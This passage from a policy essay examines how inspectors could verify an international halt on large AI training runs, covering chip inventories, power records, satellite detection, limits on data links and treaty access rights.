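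The best evidence of what a cluster did is therefore in its logs and in the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By a common rule of thumb, an efficient run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model with about 90 billion weights, which take up less than 200 gigabytes. Someone could copy them to a portable drive and erase the originals, and the chemical treaty's rules would let that person leave unsearched. The rules would also let the state log off its computers, which at a data centre would keep inspectors from the main evidence.

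Electricity records are harder to erase if a utility company holds them. A cluster of 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts, so the 70-hour run would use roughly 700 megawatt-hours. But Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari adds that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

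The chips are the most durable evidence. Ten thousand of them fill about 1,250 servers, which a government could not easily remove unnoticed within a day. Such a cluster at an undeclared site is a violation whatever it was computing, so a fast right of entry may be enough there. At a declared site the chips are legal, and inspectors need to know what they computed. Inspectors reconstructed South Africa's nuclear production years later, but they could not do the same for a data centre unless someone had kept reliable records. Monitoring of declared sites therefore has to start when the halt does.

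### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long various methods would take to prepare. The table adds Ansari's figures for counting operations inside the chip.

| Method | Feasibility | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and counting them in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Limiting data links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
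| Monitoring what enters and leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by timing their signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running parts of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Attaching secure monitoring processors to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to become widespread |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024. In April 2026, Ansari still classed re-running and secure monitoring processors as needing research, so governments should not assume that two years of the preparation are already done.

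**Chip inventories** are technically easy. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdles to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres periodically. But Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates the feasibility of hardware inventories as low because no international body has the power to demand them, though a treaty could create a body that does.

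The first inventory would still have gaps. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips. New chips are easier to follow, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking will become harder if governments delay.

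**Continuous monitoring of declared sites** also relies on familiar methods. Inspectors can watch the doors, install cameras and check that nobody adds or removes chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner can switch it off, and inspectors can confirm this from its power use. A shutdown would disrupt other services at a site that also runs hospital records or banking, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips in separate buildings. They also recommend keeping the chips away from military bases.

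**Finding undeclared sites** is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. Centres of this size need large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a small building. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

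Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out that a government could deliberately hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their estimate rests on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Governments might also try unusual locations, such as underwater. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated how easily underwater data centres could be detected.

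The clusters that satellites find most easily could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within about three days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 29 days, long enough for an inspection, but inspectors would probably learn of it only if someone told them. If the right of entry required satellite evidence, inspectors would therefore be unable to enter many of the sites where they had time to act.

### Checking what chips compute

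Limits on data links could be ready sooner than the other methods for checking what chips compute. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Training across many groups requires them to exchange large amounts of data continually, but answering users' questions requires much less and could continue. Inspectors would need to check the cables and cameras but not read any code.

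On the assumptions used above, a group of 128 chips would need about 229 days to complete 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a little over two days to complete 10²². The limits would therefore slow a banned run but would not prevent the medium-sized runs that the Scher draft would allow only with approval. Developers are also learning to train over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

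In another approach, the operator records the data, settings and intermediate versions of a training run, and inspectors check the record by repeating randomly chosen parts of the run on a computer that both sides trust. Inspectors must also account for the rest of the chips' time, because an accurate record of one run doesn't rule out another. Operators sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheating operator could hide other work in the difference.

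Software that classifies activity from outside measurements has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it, according to Ansari. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get around monitoring devices inside or beside chips until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Researchers are still working on devices outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is about how to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster when the two sides do not trust the same processors.

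Greater access can make up for immature technology. If inspectors may read the code running on a cluster, they need fewer special devices. But Scher and Thiergart suggest that in a future crisis this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

### Talking to people and limiting research

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of both depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal those people are. Rewards may help, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, offers the American financial regulator's programme as a model. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The Scher draft also offers whistleblowers asylum, which could be extended to their families.

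Limits on research are the hardest to verify, because much of the work needs few chips. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Developers had made about half of those advances with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. A cluster that small falls below the Scher draft's limit of 16, so inspectors counting chips would miss it.

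Scher lists 28 ways to monitor research or discourage violations, from resident auditors to automated code review. One of the more promising is to check training on large, monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might develop an idea on eight chips but would probably want many more to exploit it. These checks would make the results of secret research harder to use, though they would not stop the research itself.

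Automated research would make the problem worse. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need fewer human experts, leaving fewer people who might report it.

### What to settle before entry into force

No treaty has tested this set of rights. The recommendations below are inferences from the chemical and nuclear cases and from the timing of AI training.

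The treaty's first text should let inspectors enter undeclared places by a fixed deadline. It should also let the inspectorate's own staff start an inspection, because no government has requested one under the chemical treaty. Staff should be able to act on credible human testimony as well as technical data, and neither a suspected state nor its allies should be able to block a request. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That would suit a halt led by two rivals better than the consensus rule in the Scher draft, provided that neither government could dismiss the judge once a case began.

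A right to pause computing would ease the timing problem. Baker and colleagues list temporary pauses among the responses to ambiguous evidence, after requests for clarification and closer investigation. Governments could agree that a suspect cluster must stop within an hour or two of a request and stay paused while the two sides arrange access. A legitimate operator would lose a few days of work in a false alarm. The government might deny that an undeclared site had anything to pause, but a sharp drop in the site's power use after the request would contradict that denial.

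The original treaty text should also require baseline inventories of chips, both in storage and in use, and require manufacturers to hand over past sales records. The duty to preserve logs and power records should apply from signature, since a government could otherwise destroy the evidence before ratification. Managed-access rules should let a state hide a model's contents from inspectors, but not wipe or disconnect the machines before the inspectors arrive.

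The first text should also keep the Scher draft's rule that chips stay off if inspectors cannot check their use. The rule makes perfecting the monitoring technology less urgent, because owners who want to use their chips have a reason to accept whatever method is available.

### What can change later, and what nobody can yet define

The treaty needs initial training limits, cluster sizes and lists of approved equipment, but these can be changed later by a technical procedure like the one used for the Novichoks. An AI version would have to work much faster and give the two leading powers no veto. Raising a threshold should require a larger majority than lowering it, so that a later vote cannot easily leave inspectors with little they have the right to inspect.

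The deadline for access should also be easier to shorten than the chemical treaty's 108 hours. An AI agreement could set a maximum in its main text and let the inspectorate reduce it with experience.

Governments cannot yet write exact rules that separate permitted from forbidden computing or define dangerous research. A list of banned methods would go out of date, while a general ban on "advancing AI" could catch medical research and ordinary software. The first treaty text could state the purpose, require organisations doing closely related work to register, and give a technical body a deadline for proposing definitions. Until then, inspectors could concentrate on large clusters, where violations are clearer.

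### The main objections and some ways to meet them

Rival governments may refuse such intrusive access because data centres hold commercial and military secrets, and a tool that can monitor a chip might also be used to sabotage it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declaring data centres would therefore have a precedent, but reading a rival's model would be more intrusive.

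Governments could reduce that intrusion by letting each state choose how to satisfy inspectors. A state might let a jointly secured computer test its records and report only whether they comply, accept slow links between small groups of chips, or switch the chips off. The secured computer protects secrets only if the technology works, while switching the chips off protects them fully but leaves the state unable to use the chips. Remote off-switches are best left out at the start, because Ansari expects many states to reject them over the leverage they would give whoever controlled them.

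If the United States or China refused to let inspectors count its chips or enter suspect sites, no compromise would work, because the other could not rely on the halt. The two countries would do better to sign a smaller agreement, such as one to notify each other of large training runs, than to call the halt a verified ban.

Another objection is that early rules may lock in the wrong technology. Scher and Thiergart think limits on data links depend heavily on how developers train models today, whereas re-running declared work and letting inspectors read code would probably still work if methods changed. The treaty text should therefore define what inspectors must be able to establish and leave the choice of instruments to an annex. Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could keep AI below a fixed level of ability indefinitely, since chips and training methods keep improving. That is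 a good reason to review the limits regularly, but inspectors would need access for as long as the limits applied.

The strongest case for starting with weaker inspections comes from Baker's nuclear study. All the most effective nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones, which helped governments get used to inspections and build the legal authority for them. Baker recommends an incomplete first system with the powers to close its gaps quickly. A treaty can follow this advice and still settle access rights early, by granting full powers at the start and improving the inspection methods later. But the weaker nuclear systems missed secret facilities for years, and an AI halt with the same weakness could fail within a week.

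Long negotiations might also outlast the need for a halt. Chemical weapons negotiators took eight years to turn the American draft of 1984 into a finished treaty. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. But the committees that wrote the 1971 nuclear safeguards model and the Additional Protocol each finished in less than a year, partly because they could build on earlier IAEA work. Governments could prepare the main inspection clauses for an AI halt now, before they agree on the training limit.

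Governments could also begin trial inspections before an agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test methods that a treaty might later need, including video tours of data centres in which a remote auditor directs the camera. In the chemical weapons trial inspections of the 1980s, governments inspected only their own facilities. A better exercise would let one country hide a small cluster or an unapproved training run and have another country's inspectors look for it.

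The first text can set deadlines for the parts that remain unfinished. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* gave the OPCW's staff 30 days after entry into force to propose inspectors. An AI agreement could give its technical body six months to approve monitoring equipment and a year to produce a method for checking chip use. Deadlines have little force unless missing them triggers a consequence, such as the automatic start of inspections at unlisted chemical plants. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that large clusters stay off, or run only with restricted links, until the annex is ready.

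Under such a default, if one country depended much more on its data centres, the other could delay the annex to hurt it. Negotiators might reduce that temptation by requiring both countries to keep the same share of their capacity switched off, and by letting the judge or another neutral body adopt a temporary method if talks failed.
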